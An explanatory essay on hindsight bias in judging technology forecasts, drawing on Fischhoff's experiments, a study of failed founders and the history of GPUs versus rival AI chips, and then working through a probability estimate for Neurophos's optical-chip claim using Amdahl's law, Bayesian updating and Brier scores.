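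People who can easily explain an outcome may also mistake that ease for proof that they could have foreseen it. Self-esteem has a more complicated effect. Some studies find less hindsight bias after bad outcomes and others find more. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had control over a bad outcome prefer to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders prefer to say that they knew. If so, HP's managers would remember the failure of The Machine as less foreseeable than it seemed at the time, and HP's critics would remember it as more foreseeable.

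The forms of hindsight bias don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to what happened than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. So a founder who sincerely says "I never saw it coming" may still misremember the odds they gave.

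### Nixon's visits and the Gurkha war

The first study of remembered forecasts used President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) gave students in Israel 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao, and asked for the probability of each. After the visit, between two weeks and several months after the forecasts, they unexpectedly asked just under 120 of the students to recall their probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

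For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, with 57% remembering lower probabilities than they had given.

Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the median remembered probabilities:

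if the event happened: remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original

if it did not happen: remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original

A student who originally said 40% would typically remember saying about 69% if the event happened and 32% if it didn't. These figures are rough because some of the medians are based on five or fewer answers.

Misremembering their forecasts also hid the students' mistakes from them. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance. A student judging by memory would have seen few big surprises and little reason to forecast differently.

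Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, tested people who had made no forecast. They read about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group learned nothing about how it ended. Four other groups each read a final sentence giving a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. At least three of these endings were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

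Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychiatric cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than people who had read no ending did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. People also weighed the evidence differently depending on the ending they had read. Those told that the British won thought it important that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those told that the Gurkhas won thought it rather unimportant.

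In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates of how likely that ending was were still 9.2 points too high on average, so the students had hardly managed to ignore what they had been told.

### How large the effect is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. This effect is modest, and means that a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do. With no bias, the figure would be 50%.

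Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. Pooling all its comparisons gave an effect of 0.12 with an interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which suggests a weak effect rather than none. Both studies asked people to imagine not knowing an outcome, so they provide little evidence about how well people remember forecasts they actually made.

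The wording of the question may also matter. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first judged an outcome with hindsight and then judged it again as if they didn't know what had happened. Their average estimate fell from 59% to 49%, about what people gave when they answered without hindsight first. People can apparently set an outcome aside in some conditions, perhaps because answering both questions makes the difference clear.

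### Founders who remembered lower odds

The study closest to hardware startups is *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* by Cassar and Craig (2009), which used a US survey of people trying to start a business. Out of 705 of them, it follows 198 who later gave up and had estimated their chances both before and after doing so. Before giving up, they put their chance of success at 77.3% on average. Afterwards, they recalled having put it at 58.8%. The median fell from 80% to 50%.

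However, the two questions differed. The first was how likely the business was to be operating in five years, whoever owned it. The second was what the probability had been, "when you got involved", that it would become an operating business. Surviving for five years is harder than opening, so the change in wording should have raised the recalled figure, and the true bias may be larger than 18.5 points.

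The timing of the two figures could make the bias look larger than it was. The founders gave the first figure when they were already working on the business, but the second referred to the day they began. If their confidence had grown between that day and the first figure, part of the gap would reflect accurate memory. Cassar and Craig say that any change in confidence over that period would only make the bias harder to detect, but that is true only if confidence had fallen.

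Memories were also very noisy. The odds founders recalled differed from the odds they had originally given by an average of 30 points in either direction, and the correlation between the two was only 0.15. The median recalled figure was exactly 50%, which suggests that some founders no longer remembered and simply chose the middle. Comparing them with founders who succeeded would help to separate forgetting from hindsight bias, because hindsight bias should raise the odds that successful founders recall.

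Despite these weaknesses, the result matters for how founders learn, because someone who remembers giving a failed company a 59% chance has less reason to correct for optimism than someone who remembers saying 77%. In the survey, 86% of the founders who had quit thought their next business would have a better chance, and about 2% said they would never try again.

It is less certain whether hindsight bias itself makes people more confident. Roese and Vohs cite a betting experiment in which participants nudged towards hindsight bias became more willing to make similar bets. But Silverstein (2025) set out to test this link in a dissertation, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, and wrote there that no empirical evidence supported it.

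### Were GPUs always going to win?

The table compares two beliefs that are easy to hold in 2026 with what people wrote or did between 2014 and 2019. The first is that GPUs were always going to dominate AI, and the second is that their rivals were always hype.

| Year | Statement or action | GPUs sure to win? | Rivals all hype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | LeCun doubts that TrueNorth's approach will ever outpace the fastest processors, but thinks other special-purpose chips may be useful | – | partly supports |
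| 2015 | Google starts using its TPU, designed to give ten times the cost-performance of GPUs | against | against |
| 2016 | Intel buys Nervana and promises a hundredfold gain over GPUs | against | against |
| 2017 | Feldman points out that Nvidia and Google have essentially achieved Nervana's original tenfold goal | partly supports | against |
| 2019 | SoftBank, a large technology investor, sells its entire stake in Nvidia | against | – |
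| 2019 | Englund, who advises a competitor, warns that Luminous may struggle to scale up its optical chip | – | partly supports |
| 2019 | Intel buys Habana for about $2 billion | against | against |

This historical comparison does not measure hindsight bias. It covers a few well-documented statements, and nobody has asked the people who made them what they now remember believing. To measure the bias, a researcher would have to ask analysts who published forecasts in, say, 2016 to recall their estimates before looking them up.

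Well-informed companies did not treat the victory of GPUs as certain. Google and Intel invested in alternatives to GPUs, which is better evidence of doubt than a startup's advertising. But this does not prove that they expected GPUs to lose. A company might reasonably pay $350 million for a 20% chance at a huge market. SoftBank may also have sold its Nvidia shares for reasons unrelated to rival chips, since Nvidia's share price had recently fallen by about half.

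The GPUs that succeeded were different from those of 2014. Nvidia added tensor cores in 2017 and adopted shorter number formats, so its chips came to resemble the specialised ones that were supposed to replace them. Someone who predicted in 2014 that AI would need circuits built for matrix multiplication was right, even if that person expected another company to sell them. GPUs also have not displaced specialised chips everywhere, since Google trains its leading models on TPUs.

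### Were the rivals always hype?

People who remember that experts were sceptical of these particular claims are correct, because several sceptics published their doubts before the results were in. Aaronson wrote in 2008 that D-Wave's planned machine might not beat a conventional computer on any practical problem. LeCun's and Englund's doubts also turned out to be right.

Not every rival deserves that scepticism. Engineers had good reasons in 2019 to doubt that Cerebras could cool and power a wafer-sized chip, but the company delivered systems that year. Serious researchers were also enthusiastic about some devices that later disappointed. In 2015, Scientific American's *Memcomputers* described components "closer to neurons than to transistors" that would make computers much faster and more efficient. It was written by researchers explaining their own field, and its claims were harder to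 dismiss then than they are now.

Luminous promised an optical AI chip in 2019, and three years later its chief executive dismissed optical computing as a science project. A change of mind like this is not evidence of hindsight bias, because he may have learned something in between. It would be hindsight bias if he now wrongly remembered having held the later view in 2019.

### A forecaster grades an old story

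Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, has assessed his own forecast. In 2011 he published a story about an artificial mind that runs on brain-like circuits, perhaps made with memristors, and thinks about a million times faster than a person. In the story, ordinary computers are far too slow to show the mind moving pictures, so it mostly reads and writes text. About twelve years later, a reader asked him how the predictions had turned out.

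Cannell conceded that brain-inspired chips were making only slow progress and that memristors had been "overhyped and crashed", though he thought they might still arrive. Large clusters of GPUs had appeared instead. He wrote that these could run smaller language models very fast, but could not run big brain-like networks at high speed. He thought he had been right that highly parallel computers would be important, pointing to Nvidia's growth, and that AI's early economic advantage would be in writing text.

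Readers can check these grades against the original discussion. Cannell said in 2011 that memristors were not crucial to his argument. Without that comment, calling their failure a minor miss would look like an excuse invented afterwards.

His successes deserve more doubt. He wrote that the story was right about text "for the right reasons", but language models are good at text largely because developers had enormous amounts of it to train them on, and the mind in the story used text for a different reason. He also attributed Nvidia's rise entirely to putting old parallel supercomputers on single chips, a one-cause explanation that makes the outcome seem inevitable. Because he attached no probabilities to his predictions, nobody can tell whether his confidence was justified.

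### What helps

Fischhoff concluded in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

A written forecast avoids the problem if someone looks it up instead of relying on memory. Having made a forecast gives little protection by itself. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before Nixon's visits what they would have said. These students' answers were biased about as often as the memories of students who had made forecasts.

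Fischhoff and Beyth describe a mistake that a record of the forecast can prevent. Suppose someone gave an event a 30% chance, was unprepared when it happened, and now remembers having said 50%. They may resolve to prepare for anything with a 50% chance, and would then be unprepared again the next time an event they gave 30% happened. With a record of the original figure, they could see that they need to prepare for less likely events too.

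*Hindsight bias*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, recommends writing predictions down in advance. It wrongly attributes the Gurkha experiment to the paper on Nixon's visits, an error a reader found by searching that paper.

A record helps less if it is vague or if people consult only part of it. Intel put its hundredfold promise in writing but did not say which GPUs it meant or how many. In his later notes on D-Wave, Jurvetson followed the number of qubits more closely than the speed he had predicted. Recording the reasons for a forecast also helps, because people who know the outcome change their minds about which facts were important.

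When no record of the original expectation exists, the best-supported way to reduce hindsight bias is to argue for an outcome that didn't happen. In an experiment described by Roese and Vohs, doctors read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though still some. Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Their analysis combined different techniques, so it doesn't show that this one fails, but it is a reason not to expect too much from it.

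Asking people for too many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias instead of reducing it. In several experiments, people who had to think of ten ways things could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of two. Thinking of ten is difficult, and they took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. The effect disappeared when researchers led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives.

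Which alternative someone imagines also affects how inevitable the real outcome seems. The thought that HP would have succeeded if it had owned a memory factory can make its failure seem more inevitable, because it offers a satisfying explanation of that failure. For Nvidia, someone might instead imagine that Google had sold TPUs to every large company from 2016, or that Nvidia had waited until 2020 to add tensor cores. Neither would have required new physics, and in either case people might now remember the GPU as a graphics chip that was used only briefly for AI.

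## How to put a probability on the next claim

A written forecast protects against hindsight bias much better if it includes a probability. The seven steps in this section show how to estimate one, using a claim that is still unresolved. Neurophos, a startup in Austin, Texas, says its optical chip, the Tulkas T100, will reach 470 petaflops (4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second) on 4-bit numbers while drawing 1 to 2 kilowatts. Press reports describe this as ten times the performance of Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

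### What Neurophos has promised

The T100 multiplies by sending light through a grid of about 1,000 by 1,000 modulators, each holding one weight. According to xpu.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution*, the modulators are made of a metamaterial, which gets its optical properties more from its fine structure than from its chemistry. Neurophos says they are 10,000 times smaller than the usual optical parts, which are about 2 millimetres long. The grid's size is an advantage because a grid 1,000 wide can do up to 500 multiplications per conversion between electronics and light, while one 128 wide can do at most 64.

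TechRadar's *This startup, backed by Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing* reports that Neurophos expects full production in mid-2028 at the earliest, with first shipments in the thousands. *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026) reports that the company also planned to let potential customers evaluate hardware during 2026.

Press reports differ on which Nvidia product is used for the comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates-backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors 10,000x smaller* names the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, while TechSpot names Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Nvidia's published specifications show which is correct.

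| Comparator | Petaflops, 4-bit | T100's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU, counting zeros it can skip | 50 | 9.4 |
| One Rubin GPU, without skipping | 35 | 13 |
| Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, counting zeros it can skip | 3,600 | 0.13 |

"Ten times" therefore fits a comparison with a single GPU, and the T100 would have only about an eighth of the rack's rated speed. The power figures also fit this reading. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* lists one Rubin GPU at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, so the GPUs in a rack would together draw about 130 kilowatts.

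The 470-petaflop figure also needs checking. A 1,024 by 1,024 grid that does one multiplication and one addition at every point, 56 billion times a second, runs at 117 petaflops. The advertised figure is four times that, although press reports describe only one grid per chip. The T100 combines two large pieces of silicon, which might account for a factor of two. According to xpu.pub, Neurophos rates its planned eight-chip server at 2,000 petaflops, or 250 per chip. At that speed, a T100 would be 5 times as fast as a Rubin GPU instead of 9.4 times.

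Neurophos has made larger claims too. According to TechRadar's *US startup set to test new CPU*, the company said in 2025 that one chip would match 100 GPUs using 1% of the energy, and it mentioned clock speeds above 100 gigahertz, almost twice the T100's 56. In its funding announcement, published by Silicon Catalyst (2026), Neurophos promises "up to 100x the performance and energy efficiency of current leading chips" and a "drop-in replacement for GPUs". But the T100 is meant to work alongside GPUs and do only part of their job. The tenfold claim is the better one to judge because readers can identify what it is measured against.

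### Step 1: Write the claim so that someone can score it

The claim becomes four statements:

1. By 31 December 2028, an outside customer has bought and received a T100.
2. By the same date, an independent test measures at least 470 petaflops of 4-bit matrix multiplication on no more than 2 kilowatts, accurately enough for a language model to keep its test scores.
3. On that date, a system with T100s handles a named language model's work with at least 1.5 times as many tokens per joule as the best GPU system on sale.
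4. T100 sales pass $1 billion in one calendar year by the end of 2030.

Neurophos has promised only the first two, though many readers would take "ten times Nvidia" to imply the other two as well. Scoring only the full set could unfairly count a working product as a failure, so the record should give separate probabilities for the product and for wide use.

The deadline of the end of 2028 is slightly generous, since Neurophos has said mid-2028 is the earliest date for full production. The factor of 1.5 and the billion dollars are judgements, and it is important to choose them now, before anyone knows which numbers would suit the outcome.

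### Step 2: Turn the headline multiple into a system gain

A language model first processes its input, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. The T100 is meant for prefill. *Rubin CPX*, a technical note, explains that arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decoding. Peddie's *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power* reports that Neurophos is aiming for a memory bandwidth of 20 terabytes a second. One Rubin GPU already has 19.2, so the T100 could decode only about 4% faster.

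Memory bandwidth can also limit prefill. At 4 bits per weight, each byte holds two weights, and each weight is used in two operations per token, so each byte read from memory supports four operations per token. To do 470 petaflops with 20 terabytes a second, the chip must do 23,500 operations per byte, which means processing about 5,900 tokens together. With 1,000 tokens at a time, memory would limit it to 80 petaflops, or 1.6 times a Rubin GPU's rated speed. Long documents and large groups of requests would suit the chip much better than short questions.

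Amdahl's law turns these considerations into a system gain. Suppose prefill takes half of a GPU's time on some workload, and the optical grid can take over 90% of prefill. Then f is 0.45, and with k = 9.4

S = 1/(0.55 + 0.45/9.4) = 1.7

If the customer mostly feeds in long documents and wants short answers, prefill might take 90% of the time. Then f is 0.81 and S is 3.6. A data centre could keep both kinds of chip busy by sending many requests through them at once, and S would then be the gain in work per chip-hour.

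Neurophos seems to have the second kind of customer in mind. Its chief executive, Patrick Bowen, told reporters he imagined pairing a rack of 256 T100s with a future Nvidia rack. On paper, the T100s would do about 120 exaflops, and Data Center Dynamics gives 15 for the Nvidia rack. Both racks would stay busy only if prefill made up nearly 90% of the work.

These gains are still optimistic because they leave out conversion between chips and any loss of accuracy. According to xpu.pub, the eight-chip server would also do only 1.6 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, compared with 4 for one Rubin GPU. If that figure is right, GPUs would have to handle most steps that need higher precision.

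### Step 3: Divide by the moving baseline

Suppose a new part is 100 times faster than the one it replaces but takes over only 60% of the work, so the whole machine runs 2.5 times as fast. If the part takes three years to reach the market and conventional machines improve 1.4-fold a year, they will be 2.7 times as fast as before by then. The new machine would be slower than a conventional one, running at 2.5/2.7, or about 0.9, of its speed. If the part takes over 95% of the work, the new machine would be 16.8/2.7, or about 6, times as fast as a conventional one.

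Simple division is too harsh if the buyer combines the new part with the latest conventional chips, because the rest of the work then speeds up as well. Only the new part's own advantage shrinks. If g is the improvement in conventional chips,

S = 1/((1 − f) + f × g/k)

For the hundredfold part, this formula gives 2.4 instead of 0.9 when f is 0.6, and 13 instead of 6 when f is 0.95. It suits an add-on such as the T100, while simple division suits a sealed machine with a fixed design.

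The T100's production is planned for about two years after the Rubin GPU. The rated speed of AI chips has grown 1.6-fold a year, so g is about 2.6 over two years, which lowers the T100's multiple from 9.4 to 3.7. The system gain drops from 1.7 to 1.5 for the mixed workload and from 3.6 to 2.4 for long documents.

Nvidia's roadmap also gives a baseline, but a less reliable one. In 2025 the company planned to release Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027. At 100 petaflops per package, that chip would cut the T100's multiple to 4.7. Tom's Hardware lists a further generation, Feynman, for 2028. But Nvidia has reportedly dropped the four-die package (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*), and the rack for Rubin Ultra has reportedly been delayed to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). If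 Nvidia misses its dates, a new device can compare better against Nvidia's chips than the roadmap suggests.

The baseline could also improve faster than the trend. Nvidia advertises that a Vera Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a comparable rack from the previous generation, Blackwell. That is Nvidia's own figure for one model with long inputs, but it shows how much memory, networking and software can add to the gain in a chip's rated performance.

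### Step 4: Multiply the conditional probabilities

For all four statements to come true, each has to come true in turn. The values here are illustrative.

| Statement | Chance if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| A customer receives a T100 on time | 0.3 | 30% |
| It meets its specification | 0.4 | 12% |
| It beats the GPU systems then on sale | 0.5 | 6% |
| Sales pass $1 billion a year | 0.5 | 3% |

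Neurophos says ordinary chip factories can make its modulators, which would make timely delivery more likely, but the company was still working on a proof-of-concept chip in January 2026.

The 0.4 for meeting the specification may be too high. At 1 to 2 kilowatts, 470 petaflops means 235 to 470 trillion operations per joule. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put the upper limit for the optical designs they studied at 15 trillion. Neurophos's larger grid and 4-bit numbers should help, but together they would have to improve on that limit by a factor of at least 16. Anyone who finds that implausible could use 0.1, which would bring the final figure below 1%.

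Each factor has to be conditional on the earlier statements being true. Suppose a chip ships on time in 30 of 100 possible futures and meets its specification in 12 of those 30. In the other 70 it is late, often because it doesn't work well, and it meets the specification by the deadline in only 7. The overall chance of meeting the specification is then 19%. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.19 gives about 6%, half the correct answer of 12%, because it counts the same technical failures twice.

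Knowing that a product shipped on time can also lower the probability that it performs as advertised, because a company may meet its date by accepting a slower product. Intel did this when it put 3D XPoint into ordinary drives. This is one reason not to assume that a T100 delivered on time would also perform as advertised.

Splitting a forecast into many stages tends to make it too low. Suppose a sceptic splits timely delivery into five stages: design, manufacture, packaging, software and acceptance by a customer. If each stage has a probability of 0.8, the product is 33%, and if each has 0.7, it is 17%. Slightly too much doubt at each stage roughly halves the result, although each number looks reasonable by itself. A team that has solved four hard problems is also more likely than average to solve another, but people find it hard to imagine that four stages have gone well and may give the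 fifth the same odds they would have given it at the start.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. Neurophos could deliver a year late and still sell well, or customers could buy a T100 that was no better than a GPU because they couldn't get enough GPUs. The four statements exclude both routes, so 3% would be too low for an investor who cares only about sales. That investor should estimate the probability of each route separately and add it to the 3%.

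### Step 5: Compare the result with the base rate

Past cases suggested base rates of 5% to 25% for a product with roughly the promised advantage and 1% to 10% for wide use. The chain gives 12% and 3%, both inside those ranges. This agreement is weak support, because anyone who knows the ranges can choose factors that lead to them. It would be better for one person to build the chain and another to estimate the base rates before they compare results.

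If the chain of probabilities and the base rate disagree, the forecaster should look for a reason. A chain that comes out far below the base rate may use probabilities that don't assume the earlier steps succeeded, or it may leave out a route to success. If it comes out far above, the forecaster may have trusted the company's account too much. The case may also be unusual. For example, a firm with a finished chip and a factory deserves a higher probability than the average for startups with neither.

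When no good reason turns up, a compromise is sensible. Averaging works best on odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the chain gives the product a 1.5% chance and the base rate suggests 12%. The odds are 0.015 and 0.136. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of 0.046, or a probability of about 4%. An ordinary average of the two probabilities would be nearly 7%, and it would barely change if the lower estimate were 0.1% instead of 1.5%.

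### Step 6: Update when new evidence arrives

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a probability:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A 3% chance corresponds to odds of 3 to 97. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises those odds to 30 to 97, which is a probability of 30/127, or about 24%.

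The chain gives a possible example of evidence that strong. Suppose a trustworthy test proves that a customer received a T100 on time and that the chip meets its specification. Such a test would be possible in 12 of the 100 imagined futures. Wide use follows in 3 of those 12, so the probability of wide use becomes 25%. The likelihood ratio is about 11, because the test would be possible in all 3 futures with wide use but in only 9 of the other 97.

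We can therefore judge evidence better by asking how often a project that later failed would also have produced it. The ratios in this table are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Neurophos in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own simulations | about 1 | cited since 2025 |
| New funding or well-known recruits | 1 to 1.5 | both |
| The company's tests of a part | 1.5 to 3 | proof-of-concept chip in testing |
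| A customer's trial of a complete system | 2 to 5 | pilot planned for 2027 |
| An independent benchmark against current GPUs | about 10 | none reported |
| Repeat orders from customers who have tested it | 20 or more | none reported |

Simulations are the weakest evidence because nearly every startup has favourable ones. Funding is only slightly better, since Optalysys and Luminous both raised money for products they never delivered. An independent benchmark is far more informative, but it can still use a task that suits the device. Repeat orders are the best evidence because the customer knows the device's cost, faults and software and has still bought more.

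Microsoft's interest is moderate evidence for Neurophos's claims. Microsoft's venture fund invested in Neurophos, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft is "actively exploring the benefits" of the chips. Microsoft is technically capable and has presumably examined the design. But an investor also gains from praising it, so an order from a customer with no stake in Neurophos would be stronger evidence.

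In September, Neurophos (2026) announced that it had quadrupled its workforce, appointed a new chief technology officer and added Graphcore's former chief executive to its board. It also planned to open a small production site in Austin by the end of the year. The site would be the most useful of these signs, because a company seldom needs one before it has a product to make. The announcement included no benchmarks or firm orders.

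The probability should also change when expected evidence fails to appear. Neurophos planned to have hardware ready for customers to evaluate in 2026. Suppose the chance of missing that date is 40% if the T100 eventually comes into wide use and 80% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and a miss would lower the 3% estimate to about 1.5%.

Counting evidence twice or treating related reports as independent can exaggerate the effect of good news. The January funding had already influenced the 3%, so reading about it again is no reason to raise the figure. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 27, but three articles about the same interview justify only one update.

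### Step 7: Score the forecast

When the deadline arrives, the Brier score measures how far the forecast was from the outcome. It is named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If the T100 never comes into wide use, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81 and a forecast of 0.03 scores 0.0009. If it does, the scores are 0.01 and 0.94.

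A habitual sceptic will usually score well on hardware claims because most of them fail, even if the sceptic can't tell good claims from bad ones. Suppose 10 of 100 claims come true, and five people each forecast all 100.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | 90% for every claim | 0.73 |
| Absolute sceptic | 0% for every claim | 0.100 |
| Habitual sceptic | 3% for every claim | 0.095 |
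| User of the base rate | 10% for every claim | 0.090 |
| Good judge | 40% for 20 claims, of which 8 come true; 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 do | 0.068 |

The habitual sceptic scores far better than the believer, but loses 9.4 points on the ten successes and only 0.08 on the ninety failures. A forecaster who gives every claim the base rate does slightly better than the sceptic, and the good judge does much better by spotting which claims deserve a higher probability. Both the good judge and the base-rate forecaster are well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as they predict, so calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful.

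One result can't show whether 3% was a good forecast for the T100. Success would be surprising, but events with a 3% probability should happen about once in 33 tries. The Brier score also barely separates very small probabilities. If a claim succeeds, someone who said 3% gets a penalty of 0.94 and someone who said 0.1% gets 0.998, although the second forecaster thought success was about 30 times less likely. Only a long record of forecasts would show the difference between them.

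### When a 3% chance is worth acting on

A small probability can matter if the possible gain is large compared with the cost of preparing for it. Suppose a data-centre operator could spend $1 million on testing the T100 and adapting its software, and that being ready early would save $100 million if the chip came into wide use. The spending breaks even at a probability of

$1 million / $100 million = 1%

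At 3%, the expected saving is $3 million, so the test is worthwhile. A non-refundable deposit of $20 million for the same saving would break even at 20%, so the operator should refuse it at 3% but might accept if an independent benchmark raised the probability to 24%. When a claim is unlikely, it is often best to pay for a cheap test and delay the large commitment.

An operator has to estimate the saving as carefully as the probability. Assuming that the T100 would do all the work of ten GPUs could justify almost any deposit. With a system gain of 1.5 to 2.4, the saving would be much smaller and the break-even probability higher.
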